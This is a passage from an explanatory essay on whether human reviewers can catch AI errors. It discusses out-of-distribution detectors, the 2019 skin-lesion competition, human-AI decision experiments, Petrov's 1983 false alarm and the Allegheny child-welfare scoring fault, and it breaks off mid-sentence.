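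The newer methods seem to react more to changed conditions than to new categories. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. One newer detector rated the original photograph as more familiar than over 99% of the new-category images, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 62% of them. They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random settings. No input is familiar to such a network, so the AUROC should be about 0.5, yet the detectors consistently rated blurred images as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. In a hospital, such a detector might flag many scans from a new machine that the software reads well, and pass a condition the software was never trained on because the image came from the old machine.

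These results cover image classifiers, most of them small by present standards. In the larger and cleaner tests of *ICONIC-444*, however, several distance methods clearly beat the simple detector. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the dataset's uniform photographs favour distance methods, while the varied scenes of ImageNet favour methods that adjust the network's internal signals. A detector's published ranking is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on head scans.

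### Why no detector can be ready for everything

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scoring formulas will not solve the problem. A classifier learns whatever separates its own categories. If its training doesn't require it to represent how dogs differ from cats, its features may not contain that information. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then used the Mahalanobis method to detect dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing.

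They then measured how much of the problem lies in the features themselves. They trained a simple separator on the classifier's features, using examples of both ordinary and unfamiliar images, which no real detector would have. Even this separator made errors, and no method that relies on the same features can do better on those images. The errors shrank slowly as networks grew. With a very large network trained on images from across the internet, the separator still fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the hand-cleaned ImageNet-OOD images.

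A detector also relies on a guess about which differences will matter. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single measurement. Suppose its values for ordinary scans follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its values for unfamiliar scans follow the same curve centred on 2. A detector that has learned the ordinary curve perfectly flags values that are improbable under it, both very high and very low, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A detector that treats higher values as less familiar gets 0.92, though it has no accurate description of ordinary scans. But if the unfamiliar scans were centred on −2, the second detector would drop to 0.08 while the first stayed at 0.86, so choosing the better detector requires knowing what the unfamiliar scans look like.

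Ensembles have the same problem. As the training data grow, the disagreement between the copies disappears, although there are as many unfamiliar inputs as before.

Training on example outliers, known as outlier exposure, helps when the examples resemble what turns up later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It recognised bottles and cans as something else, but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In a small network, outlier exposure improved the detection of most new categories but reduced accuracy under changed conditions by more than 10%.

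Shah (2026) got a more hopeful result in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* by retraining a network on unrelated images. The network classified apple leaf diseases, and Shah tested it on photographs of flowers and cars. Before retraining, the highest-probability detector had an AUROC of 0.415 on flowers and 0.482 on cars, so the network tended to be more confident about flowers than about leaves. The energy score was no better on flowers, at 0.404. Retraining with 1,600 unrelated images, to raise their energy and lower that of the leaves, increased the AUROC to 0.952 on flowers and 0.938 on cars. Accuracy on the leaves fell by only about one percentage point.

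This result comes from one small network, and anything that isn't a close-up of an apple leaf is fairly easy to tell from one. Still, it suggests that Li and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to near cases, and that training on example outliers can help detectors catch many of the gross ones. A hospital can train a detector on scans of newborns or of the wrong body part and test how well it catches them, but it cannot measure the hit rate for kinds of anomaly that nobody thought to include.

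Detectors for text have the same difficulty. Li and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it was correct 96% of the time. When detectors based on its output probabilities were set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar inputs, they missed more than 95% of the sentence pairs from one outside collection and more than 92% from another. The first collection uses the same task as the training data, so BART may have answered many of those pairs correctly, and missing them may have done little harm. The misses from the second are more serious because it uses a different task, judging whether a sentence answers a question.

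### A second model as the detector

The argument about features applies to detectors built from the classifier itself. A hospital could instead use a separate model with much broader training data, which probably includes images of babies' skulls even if the bleed software's does not.

Detectors often use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The developer writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP scores how well a new picture matches each one. The detector flags the picture as unfamiliar if no caption matches it much better than the others. This method needs no training on the ordinary images, so mistakes in their labels don't affect it.

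*COOkeD* (Humblot-Renaux, Franchi and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors of this kind. With one mid-sized version of CLIP, the basic method had an AUROC of 0.91 on far cases for ImageNet-1K but only 0.69 on near ones. On photographs of textures, which are less like the pictures CLIP does best on, its AUROC was 0.87 on far cases and 0.62 on near ones. No existing CLIP method in the comparison got above 0.70 on near cases for textures, even with a larger version of CLIP.

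Their own detector averages the probabilities from CLIP, a small classifier trained on CLIP's features, and an ordinary classifier trained on the task. This raised the near-texture figure to 0.79. The gain seems to come partly from combining different kinds of models. On a set of small photographs with many wrong training labels, one ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.78, an ensemble of three copies 0.81, and the mixed group 0.84. On textures, though, the small classifier on CLIP's features did slightly better alone than the mixed group with the same version of CLIP. In the sorting-machine tests, Krumpl and colleagues found no clear advantage for CLIP or other larger networks on near and far cases.

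A second model helps only where its mistakes differ from the first model's. In the earlier example, the software was wrong on 60 of 100 anomalies. If a second model checks its answers and misses 20% of the errors, independently of what caused them, 12 errors remain. But if 30 of the 60 errors have a cause that both models share, such as a condition missing from the training data of both, the second model may miss all 30. If it also misses 20% of the other 30, 36 errors remain. The hospital would probably not notice the extra errors, because so few of its scans are anomalies.

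Evidence from vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, suggests such overlap is common. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, used picture-and-caption matching models to find everyday objects that appear in atypical ways, such as a minor item in the background. They put an object in the harder group when the matching models agreed that it was atypical. Ten other models, some open and some proprietary, then answered about 40,000 yes/no questions and did consistently worse on atypical objects than on typical ones, even though the categories were common. So a few models' scores were enough to predict where ten others would have trouble.

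That doesn't show that the ten models gave the same wrong answers. But shared weaknesses seem likely, because some of the objects are probably hard for anyone to see, and many vision-language models read images with a component trained much like CLIP. Agreement between two such models about an odd picture is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

The same caution applies when one language model checks another's answers. A second model can expose a wrong answer that the first would give every time, provided it hasn't learned the same error. Shared errors are a risk because developers train many of these models on overlapping public text. An organisation can check for them if it has a set of anomalies with known answers. For example, if the first model is wrong on 60 of 100 anomalies and the second on 50, both would be wrong on about 30 of the same ones if their mistakes were unrelated.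 If both are wrong on 45, the second model catches only 15 of the first one's 60 errors, half as many as its own accuracy would suggest.

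## Do people recognise unfamiliar inputs better than detectors do?

A detector that misses a third of unfamiliar inputs is still useful if reviewers miss more. To compare the two, researchers need to show people and software the same inputs and let both answer "none of the above". The organisers of a 2019 skin-lesion competition did this with dermatologists and the entries from 64 research teams.

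The teams received 25,331 photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying lens that cuts out glare from the skin. Each was labelled with one of eight conditions, such as melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer, often pink) or an ordinary mole. The teams' algorithms then had to classify 8,238 new photographs, some of which showed conditions outside the eight, including scars, eczema, psoriasis and infections. The right answer for those was a ninth category, "not trained", for which the teams had received no examples.

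*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) compared the algorithms with 18 dermatologists, who classified 1,269 of the same photographs in batches of 30. About five photographs in each batch showed a condition the algorithms hadn't been trained on, and the dermatologists didn't know how many to expect. The table shows the percentage of photographs of each condition that each group classified correctly.

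| Condition | Dermatologists | All algorithms | Best three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 70% | 80% | 91% |
| Melanoma | 62% | 58% | 70% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 65% | 31% | 62% |
| Actinic keratosis (sun damage) | 43% | 44% | 83% |
| Benign keratosis | 48% | 37% | 43% |
| Dermatofibroma (harmless lump) | 50% | 33% | 73% |
| Vascular lesion | 83% | 46% | 79% |
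| Not trained | 26% | 6% | 1% |

The best three algorithms beat the dermatologists on five of the eight trained conditions. With the mix of conditions that the organisers aimed for in each batch, the algorithms would be right about 75% of the time and the dermatologists about 60%, so the dermatologists were in the same position as the radiologist whose software is more accurate than she is. The average algorithm clearly beat the dermatologists only on basal cell carcinomas and moles.

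The dermatologists did much better than any group of algorithms on the untrained conditions. The winning team had used a form of outlier exposure, collecting its own pictures of healthy skin, warts and cysts to teach its algorithm what "not trained" might look like, but the algorithm still recognised fewer than 2% of the untrained conditions.

The dermatologists' higher hit rate could still reflect a lower threshold for using the ninth category. The top 25 algorithms flagged 11% of the untrained images on average. They also wrongly flagged about 4% of trained images in the batch mix, ranging from 2% of moles to 8% of squamous cell carcinomas. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.6, far below the 2.5 of the radiologist who did net harm. With a hit rate of 26%, the dermatologists had a higher d′ than the algorithms if they wrongly flagged fewer than about 11% of trained images. Combalia and colleagues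 plot the dermatologists' false-flag rate but don't give the number. They do report that the dermatologists had a better summary AUROC on this category than the algorithms, so the dermatologists do seem to have been better than these algorithms at recognising untrained images.

### How much a 26% hit rate is worth

The dermatologists still missed about three untrained images in four. The test may explain some of these misses. They saw photographs without patients, and a patient could usually have told them that a pink mark was a surgical scar. They had practised on 90 images from the training set, which contained no untrained conditions. The ninth category also tested their memory, since a dermatologist who recognised psoriasis had to remember that it wasn't on the list of eight.

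The top 25 algorithms classified 47.1% of the untrained images as malignant, mostly as basal cell carcinomas, probably because scars and inflamed skin are also pink. The untrained images mainly showed harmless conditions, so a clinic that followed the algorithms' advice would biopsy many healthy patients. Out of 100 untrained images, 47 would lead to a biopsy. If a dermatologist caught 26 of the 100, spread evenly across the algorithms' diagnoses, she would prevent about 12 biopsies, and 35 would go ahead.

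Her flags improve overall accuracy only if she raises few enough false ones. If her "not trained" answer replaces that of the best three algorithms, she gains almost a full correct answer for each untrained image she catches. When she flags a trained image, she is always wrong, and the algorithms' 75% chance of being right is lost. By the net-gain formula, she breaks even at a false-flag rate of about 7% when one image in six is untrained, and at about 0.35% when one in 100 is. The share of untrained images in the test therefore favoured human reviewers.

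The comparison is also old. The leading entries were ensembles of image classifiers trained mainly on these 25,000 photographs, and a current model with much broader training may well recognise a scar. *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes such a model and a study in which 41 readers used it on the same online platform. But every image in that study showed one of seven standard diagnoses, so it did not test recognition of conditions outside that list.

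### Noticing, predicting failure and answering

People use "recognising an unfamiliar input" for three different abilities. A radiologist may notice that a scan is unfamiliar because it shows a newborn. She also needs to know whether the software will misread it and, if nobody else is available, to read it correctly herself.

Noticing an unusual input, predicting that the software will fail on it, and judging it correctly are separate abilities, and a reviewer can have any one without the others. She might notice that a new scanner's pictures are grainier but not know whether the software handles them well. Or she might know that the software fails on newborns but be unable to read a newborn's scan, which is less of a problem because she can refer it to a colleague who can. The ability to predict failure is the hardest to replace. A reviewer who lacks it will either flag everything odd, including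 much that the software handles well, or flag nothing. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses the term "appropriate reliance" to mean relying on the system where it is at least as capable as oneself and on oneself where it is less capable.

In the skin-lesion test, anyone who noticed that a lesion was of a new kind also knew the algorithm would fail on it, because an algorithm with no category for scars will get a scar wrong unless it outputs "not trained". With most changes in the input, a person can notice the change without knowing whether the algorithm will fail.

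*Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms* (Tschandl, Codella and colleagues, 2019) reports an earlier competition on the same kind of images, in which 511 people from 63 countries and 139 algorithms classified photographs of seven skin conditions. Experts trailed the best three algorithms by 11.4 percentage points on photographs from sources that had contributed to the training set, but by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3) on photographs from sources that had not.

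The experts were still less accurate than the algorithms, although most of the algorithms' lead disappeared, which is often a reason for optimism about human reviewers. If an expert could identify every photograph from a new source without error and decided all of them herself, she would get about 3.6 fewer right in every 100 than if she had left them to the system. In the formula, her margin A on these anomalies is negative, and no hit rate can compensate for that. A change of source counts as an anomaly because it makes the system's published accuracy a poor guide, but it is still a bad reason for her to decide the case.

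### When the system gets worse and people don't get better

The same pattern appeared in a larger experiment that deliberately separated familiar from unfamiliar cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) suspected that earlier studies had been unfair to people by testing the AI only on cases like those it had learned from. They thought people would contribute more on unfamiliar cases, because people could spot patterns that the AI had wrongly extended.

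The researchers built three prediction tasks. Participants judged whether an American defendant would break the terms of release before trial, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and which of five occupations (psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor) the subject of a short online biography had. For the first two tasks, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants of about 25 and over, then tested it on younger ones as well. For the third, they trained it on longer biographies and tested it on very short ones too. They chose the cut-offs to make the AI's accuracy drop as much as possible, which favoured people.

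The researchers recruited 1,296 people online for each task, and each person judged ten familiar cases and ten unfamiliar ones. One group in six worked without help from the AI. The table compares that group's accuracy with the AI's on the same cases.

| Task | AI, familiar | People, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 68.4% | 60.9% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
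| Reoffending | 65.5% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| Occupation | 84.1% | 63.5% | 76.6% | 68.4% |

The AI's accuracy fell by 7 to 13 points on unfamiliar cases, so the gap between it and the participants narrowed in all three tasks. But in the two tasks about defendants, the participants' accuracy also fell, by about five points. Guessing would have given 50%, and neither the AI nor the participants did much better than that on young defendants. Using a flawless detector to send every young defendant in the first task to the participants would have added less than one correct decision per 100. Sending them the short biographies in the occupation task would have led to about eight fewer.

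The other five groups saw explanations of the AI's reasoning while they practised, and three of them also saw its predictions and explanations while they made the real decisions. None of the five did significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases.

Participants responded differently to cases that were familiar and unfamiliar to the AI, but the reason is unclear. They agreed with the AI's wrong predictions about defendants less often when the defendant was young, which could mean they sensed that something was off. In the occupation task, they agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar biographies than on familiar ones. The researchers also measured agreement for people who never saw the AI's predictions, so agreement can be lower just because people and the AI used different clues. A twenty-year-old defendant isn't unfamiliar to people, and nobody told the participants that the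 AI had never seen one or asked them to flag unfamiliar cases.

Some participants could change a defendant's age or offence on the screen and see how the AI's prediction changed, which should have helped them predict failure. They found the AI's help more useful than other participants did, but their decisions were no better. They were also more likely to fixate on age and race, and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the AI.

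In a small pilot study, participants rejected predictions because the reasons looked wrong to them. One thought the AI had reversed the relationship when it linked violent offences with keeping to the terms of release. Liu and colleagues suggest the link could be real, since people facing a serious charge may be more careful. A reviewer who treats every surprising pattern as an error will reject some of the most useful patterns the system has learned.

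These participants were online workers who knew little about the cases they judged and saw seven facts about each defendant, so the results probably understate what a judge or probation officer could do. But the results show that a system can become much worse on new cases without people becoming the better choice.

### Software that does the noticing

People may know how to correct a system on unusual cases but still fail to apply the right correction to the right case. *Warnings and Endorsements* (DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested this by showing participants an AI's numerical predictions, which they could adjust. Some cases had input values similar to the training data, and others had values outside it. The ideal adjustment was larger for the cases outside the training data.

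Suppose an AI's forecasts of a shop's daily sales are 10 too low on ordinary days and 50 too low on days with a street festival. Someone who sees only one kind of day will learn to add about the right amount. Someone who sees both may add 30 every day, and will then be wrong by 20 on every forecast.

Participants behaved roughly this way, adjusting too similarly across the two kinds of case. Those who faced a mixture were on average 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who faced only one kind. People who saw only outlying cases did comparatively well, which suggests that the main difficulty was telling the cases apart, or acting on the difference, rather than working out how far to adjust.

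In a second experiment, software sorted the inputs, showing a warning when the values lay outside the training data and an endorsement when they lay inside it. Warnings alone reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements alone by 28%, and the two together by 49%. The benefit held in a third experiment with cases only just outside the training range.

A 49% reduction is large, but it doesn't undo the harm of mixing the cases. If it applied to the first experiment's figures, participants would still be 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who saw only one kind of case. Software can easily tell when a number lies outside the range of its training data, but the detectors in the previous section often can't tell when an image is unlike theirs. For forecasts and other predictions from a table of numbers, the result is fairly strong evidence for letting software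 notice the unusual case and a person decide what to do about it.

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, tested detectors on three kinds of medical software, including a skin-lesion classifier that labelled every photograph of a face as a vascular lesion. At a false-flag rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis detector caught all of the faces and the GRAM detector caught 95%. Both caught at least 95% of everyday photographs of things like cars and frogs.

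The results were much worse on skin images from a different collection. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 92% to 74%, but the Mahalanobis detector flagged only 10% of the images and GRAM only 26%. GRAM's rate can't be compared with the dermatologists' matching hit rate, because the dermatologists were looking for new conditions and GRAM was tested on a new collection of mostly familiar ones.

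Park and colleagues then turned the detectors' output into a "confidence score" from 0 to 100 and showed it to 192 members of the public along with the software's diagnosis. People trusted diagnoses with a high score more and were more willing to act on them. High scores raised trust more than low scores lowered it.

That's a concern because any input the detector doesn't flag gets a score of at least 90. On the unfamiliar skin collection, GRAM would therefore have given about three images in four a score of 90 or more, although the classifier was wrong on about a quarter of the collection. A user would see a high score and trust the diagnosis more than they should. The researchers could not have found this problem in their study, because the decisions were hypothetical and they measured participants' willingness to rely on the software without checking whether that reliance was justified.

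The researchers did test whether people learned which inputs the software could handle. After seeing the scores, participants picked from five new examples the ones they thought would score highly. Their choices overlapped fairly well with the correct ones. The number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either was 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. This may not show learning, because most people would guess without practice that software for skin lesions can't diagnose a picture of a frog, and the researchers had no group that answered the questions without seeing scores first.

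### Distorted photographs and how to grade them

Vision researchers have also compared people and machines on unfamiliar images by distorting photographs of everyday objects. In the most relevant collection, people and models had to say which of 16 kinds of object a picture showed after it had been blurred, reduced in contrast, overlaid with noise or stripped of everything except its fine edges. This tests only the third ability, answering correctly. Nobody was asked whether the picture looked odd, which would have been trivial, or the more interesting question of whether the model would fail on it.

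Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that the usual ways of scaling these tests make the comparisons unreliable. People have no fixed set of training data, so it isn't clear which images are out-of-distribution for them. The settings for different distortions can't be compared either, because the third level of blur may be far harder than the third level of noise. Some settings also destroy the picture completely, and people did no better than chance on 11 of the 65 combinations of distortion and strength.

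Averaging over settings where people and the model are both guessing can hide a real difference. Suppose people beat a model by 24 points at two moderate levels of blur, and both are guessing at two extreme levels. The average gap is 12 points, and adding further extreme levels would shrink it towards zero.

Xu and colleagues instead grade each distortion by how much it lowers people's accuracy. They convert each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)), so that a drop from 99% to 95% counts for more than one from 60% to 56%. A distortion's score is the average converted accuracy on distorted pictures minus the average on undistorted ones, divided by the usual variation in the undistorted figures. If people's accuracy falls from about 95% to about 80%, the converted figure falls from 2.94 to 1.39, and with a usual variation of 0.4 the distortion scores −3.9. The researchers sort distortions into four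 groups by this score and drop the hardest group, where people are guessing.

Models were usually more accurate than people on clear or lightly distorted pictures, but people often did better on heavily blurred ones. People's accuracy also varied less across types of distortion, while each model did well on some types and badly on others. A reviewer needs that consistency on unfamiliar inputs, though it doesn't guarantee that she will be more accurate than the model on any particular input.

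The new scale is suited to testing whether models and people make the same mistakes at the same level of difficulty, but less suited to choosing which cases to send to a reviewer. It rates a distortion as mild if people barely notice it, even if it ruins a model's accuracy, yet these are the cases where a human reviewer has most to offer. To choose cases for review, a researcher would want to grade each distortion separately by how much it reduces human accuracy and how much it reduces the model's.

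Their results on shared mistakes are encouraging for oversight, however. People tended to misread the same distorted pictures, and their mistakes almost always overlapped more with other people's than with models'. This matters because a reviewer, like a second model, helps only where her mistakes differ from the system's. Among the models, those trained on both pictures and text made the most human-like errors overall. Xu and colleagues regard human-like errors as a reason to trust a model, because people can predict them. But a reviewer is also more likely to make the same errors, which makes her less useful as a check.

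### What a fair comparison would need

None of these studies directly compares a trained reviewer with a good detector at spotting anomalies. The skin-lesion competition is closest, but its algorithms were classifiers with an extra category for conditions absent from the training data, and it ranked entries on average accuracy across all nine categories. A team that ignored the extra category lost only one-ninth of the possible score.

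A fair test in the radiologist's case would begin with one set of head scans that included routine cases and several kinds of anomaly. People who don't know how the detector works or where radiologists usually make mistakes would have to choose the anomalies. Some should be obvious, like a scan of the wrong body part, and others close to routine, like a rare condition that resembles a bleed. The set should also include harmless changes, such as scans from a new machine that the software reads correctly. Without those, flagging every slightly odd scan would look more effective than it is, whether a detector or a radiologist did it.

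Each radiologist would answer three questions about every scan: whether it is unlike what the software was built for, whether the software's answer is likely to be wrong, and what the right answer is. She would answer the first two before seeing the result of anyone else's check, and the detector would score the same two. The researchers would then compare the radiologists' and the detector's hit rates at the same false-flag rate. They should set the detector's threshold using different anomalies from those in the test, because a hospital has to choose a threshold before it knows which anomalies will turn up.

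The hardest part of comparing radiologists and software fairly is deciding what information each gets. If both see only the image, the test measures how well they read images. Giving the radiologist the patient's notes as well makes the test closer to her real job, but she may then do better only because the notes mention last week's surgery. It would be sensible to run both versions, and a third in which the software also reads the notes. If most of the radiologist's advantage came from the notes, a hospital could consider giving them to the software.

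The test would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 300 anomalies to tell an 80% hit rate from a 70% one with reasonable confidence, or fewer if radiologists and the detector tend to miss the same ones. If 1% of scans are anomalies, that means about 30,000 scans. They could save time by greatly raising the share of anomalies, as the skin-lesion organisers did, but radiologists who see an anomaly every few minutes will probably look harder for the next one than they would at work.

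One part of the test would take much less work, because anyone can score an algorithm on the 2019 skin-lesion photographs. A developer could measure how often a current model recognises untrained conditions as unfamiliar and how often it wrongly flags trained ones, provided the photographs weren't in its training data. If the model beats the dermatologists' 26% without many false flags, the best direct evidence that people are better at noticing the unfamiliar will be out of date.

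## Can reviewers spot an implausible output in work they know?

A reviewer who doesn't notice that an input is unfamiliar may still notice that the output makes no sense. But few wrong outputs are as obvious as a two-litre bleed. Most are figures that would be right for another patient, and the radiologist can doubt them only by comparing them with something else.

Suppose the software reports a 60-millilitre bleed in a man who walked into the clinic with a mild headache. A plausibility check on that figure has four parts:

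- An expectation she formed independently. From the referral note, before seeing the output, she expected a normal scan or a small bleed.
- The range of possible values. Sixty millilitres fits inside a skull, so the figure passes.
- Consistency with other evidence. People with that much blood in the brain are usually drowsy or unconscious, and this man is chatting to the nurse.
- A cause that would explain the error. Calcium deposits look bright on a CT scan, as fresh blood does, and the software may have measured one.

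When the system is usually right, a reviewer needs a specific cause for suspecting an error, because most conflicts between her impression and the output are her own mistakes. Suppose the software is wrong on 20 scans in 1,000, and her impression conflicts with 80% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. She will disagree with the software 114 times and be right in 16 of those cases, or 14%. Suppose she can also find a specific cause, such as a calcium deposit exactly where the software marked blood, for half of the real errors but only one in 50 of the false alarms. If she keeps only the doubts for which she found a cause, about 8 real errors and 2 false alarms remain, so 80% of her doubts are justified. A cause that appeared just as often when the software was right would not help her.

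### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

The reasons Petrov gave in later interviews match the parts of a plausibility check fairly well. He expected a first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so a warning of five was possible but strange. Ground radar showed nothing. The satellite system was new, and he thought its makers had rushed it into service, which gave him a likely cause for a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

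Petrov's evidence was weaker than it sounds in retrospect. Ground radar cannot see over the horizon, so it would not have shown real missiles until late in their flight. An attacker might also have begun with a few missiles aimed at command posts. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Perhaps the best argument for his decision was that faults in a new system are much more common than surprise nuclear attacks. His reasoning is a good illustration of how to doubt an output, but people know the story because he was right, and one case can't show how often people who reason this way dismiss real alarms.

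### Wrong scores at a child-abuse hotline

The best field evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault showed child-welfare staff wrong scores. Workers at the county's hotline take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send someone to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that estimates how likely a child is to be taken into care and how likely the child is to be reported again. The tool converts these estimates into scores from 1 to 20, and workers see the highest one for any child in the family. If a child's score for being taken into care is 18 or more, the case is labeled "mandatory", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

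When the tool looked up a family's records, some queries wrongly returned zero. The tool could therefore miss a long history of earlier reports, and the wrong scores were usually too low. Only about one case in ten was off by more than five points. The workers did not know about the fault, which lasted until February 2019. Researchers could later calculate the correct score for each call and check whether workers had treated the wrong scores differently.

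*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 referrals from 2015 to 2017, leaving out those where workers had no choice. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the calls whose score should have been higher and only about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since the county opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low and for 15% of the others. Workers also resisted scores that were too high, though less strongly. They investigated 66% of all calls labeled mandatory but 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake.

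These rates give a rough estimate of sensitivity (d′). If investigating a call with a score of 11 to 15 counts as judging the score too low, the workers had a hit rate of about 60% and a false-flag rate of about 30%, so their d′ was roughly 0.8. If closing a call labelled mandatory counts as judging the score too high, the rates were 43% and about 34%, and d′ was roughly 0.2. The radiologist who did net harm had a d′ of 2.5. The comparison is crude, because nobody asked the workers to look for faulty scores and they often had other reasons for their decisions. The workers did follow wrong scores less often than correct ones, but they could not reliably tell the two apart.

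In 2022 the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, published a reanalysis under almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They used regressions on 23,626 referrals to compare calls that should have had the same score, and adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the tool had shown too low a score, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high as when it had shown the correct one, and the odds that an investigation would lead to services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times as high.

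Workers investigated these calls more often than others with the same correct score, and were right to. This is slightly puzzling, because workers who had simply recognized the fault would have treated both groups alike. The likely explanation is that the fault was not random. The researchers could partly predict from a family's records whether its score would be wrong, and the families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk in ways that even the correct score did not capture. The recalculated scores may also be biased, because the records had sometimes changed since the call, for instance to list a different adult as the perpetrator. If investigations caused some of those changes, investigated calls would tend to get higher recalculated scores, though the researchers think such changes had little effect. The study is good evidence that workers didn't follow the scores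 blindly, but it can't show how much of the 30-point gap came from workers catching errors.

Workers may have found the mandatory label harder to resist. When a call got the label by mistake, the odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high as without it, and the investigations were less likely to find a family that needed help. This suggests some automation bias, with workers accepting the label instead of checking for themselves. But only 41 calls had a mistaken label, and the effect was not significant by the researchers' own threshold.

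### Why the workers could do it

The workers heard the caller's account, could ask questions, and could look up the family in the county's database, where the records were correct. They received the score only after entering everything about the call, which took 25 to 35 minutes on average. By then they had formed an expectation and had other evidence to compare the score with. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that many of the workers had learned the job before the tool existed.

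That last point worried the researchers, because new staff would not have the same training. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers who had started afterwards and 49 temporary ones. The junior workers followed the scores slightly more closely. Each extra point raised their chance of investigating by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for senior workers. But experience made no clear difference to how well they dealt with the fault. On calls without the mandatory label, all three groups were 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate when the score was too low than when it was correct.

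This is reassuring about new staff, but it doesn't settle Bainbridge's worry that skills fade when people stop practising. The junior workers had been in the job for less than two years, worked alongside senior colleagues, and still took every call themselves. The study shows that people can learn to judge calls while a tool gives them scores, but it doesn't show that they could learn this if the tool handled the ordinary calls.

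None of the groups clearly corrected scores that were too high on these calls. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger, and that scores that are too high are harder to identify as errors. The fault may also have made low scores easier to catch, because they often left out a history that the worker could see on her screen. Scores that were too high probably didn't conflict with anything so specific.

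It's also not clear that the workers noticed any errors. A worker who decides mainly on what she has heard will depart from a wrong score more often than from a right one, even if she never asks whether the score is wrong. That protects the individual family but gives nobody a reason to report a fault. The tool showed only a number, not the records behind it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have discovered the fault if they had seen that the tool was using zeros. Workers might equally have trusted the zeros and stopped checking the database.

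### Treating every disagreement as the tool's mistake

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) could observe what caseworkers said when a score surprised them, because officials in Douglas County, Colorado, filmed meetings in which teams of caseworkers decided which reports to investigate. The filming took place soon after the county introduced a similar tool. The researchers transcribed 41 meetings covering 207 reports, with an average of 12 minutes per report. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and those teams looked it up only after discussing the report and reaching a view.

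The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another thought such scores were useless because the team had to choose between investigating and not investigating. Ignoring middle scores is partly reasonable, since the risk of removal from home differed only moderately across that range. It would also have protected the caseworkers against a fault like Allegheny's, which could turn a very high score into a middling one. But anyone who relies on extreme scores to alert them will miss cases that should have had an extreme score and didn't get one.

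Some teams made a game of guessing the score, which forced them to state an expectation. One caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, and stuck with 8. When a score differed from their own judgment, caseworkers nearly always looked for something wrong with the tool. They argued that it gave too much weight to old records or to alcohol, or that it didn't take into account that the family was already seeing a social worker. They never questioned a score that matched their judgment. A high score changed only two decisions, both from closing a report to following it up.

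Some of their explanations were good, because the tool did ignore the current report. Others were based on a wrong idea of how it worked. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. The explanation "it puts too much weight on history" fits almost any family with a history, whether its score is right or wrong. In the terms of the radiologist's example, this cause turns up as often among correct outputs as among errors, so it should not have made the team more confident.

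Eiermann and colleagues found no association between the scores and the teams' decisions. They did not measure whether the tool or the caseworkers were right, so the caseworkers may have been correct to ignore the tool. But they would have ignored it even if it had been right, so they were not spotting anomalies.

### Clinicians who followed a biased model

Reviewers made the opposite mistake in a study that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. According to the trade magazine The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part in an online survey. Each saw descriptions of nine patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary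 disease. Two cases came without AI, six with an AI's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

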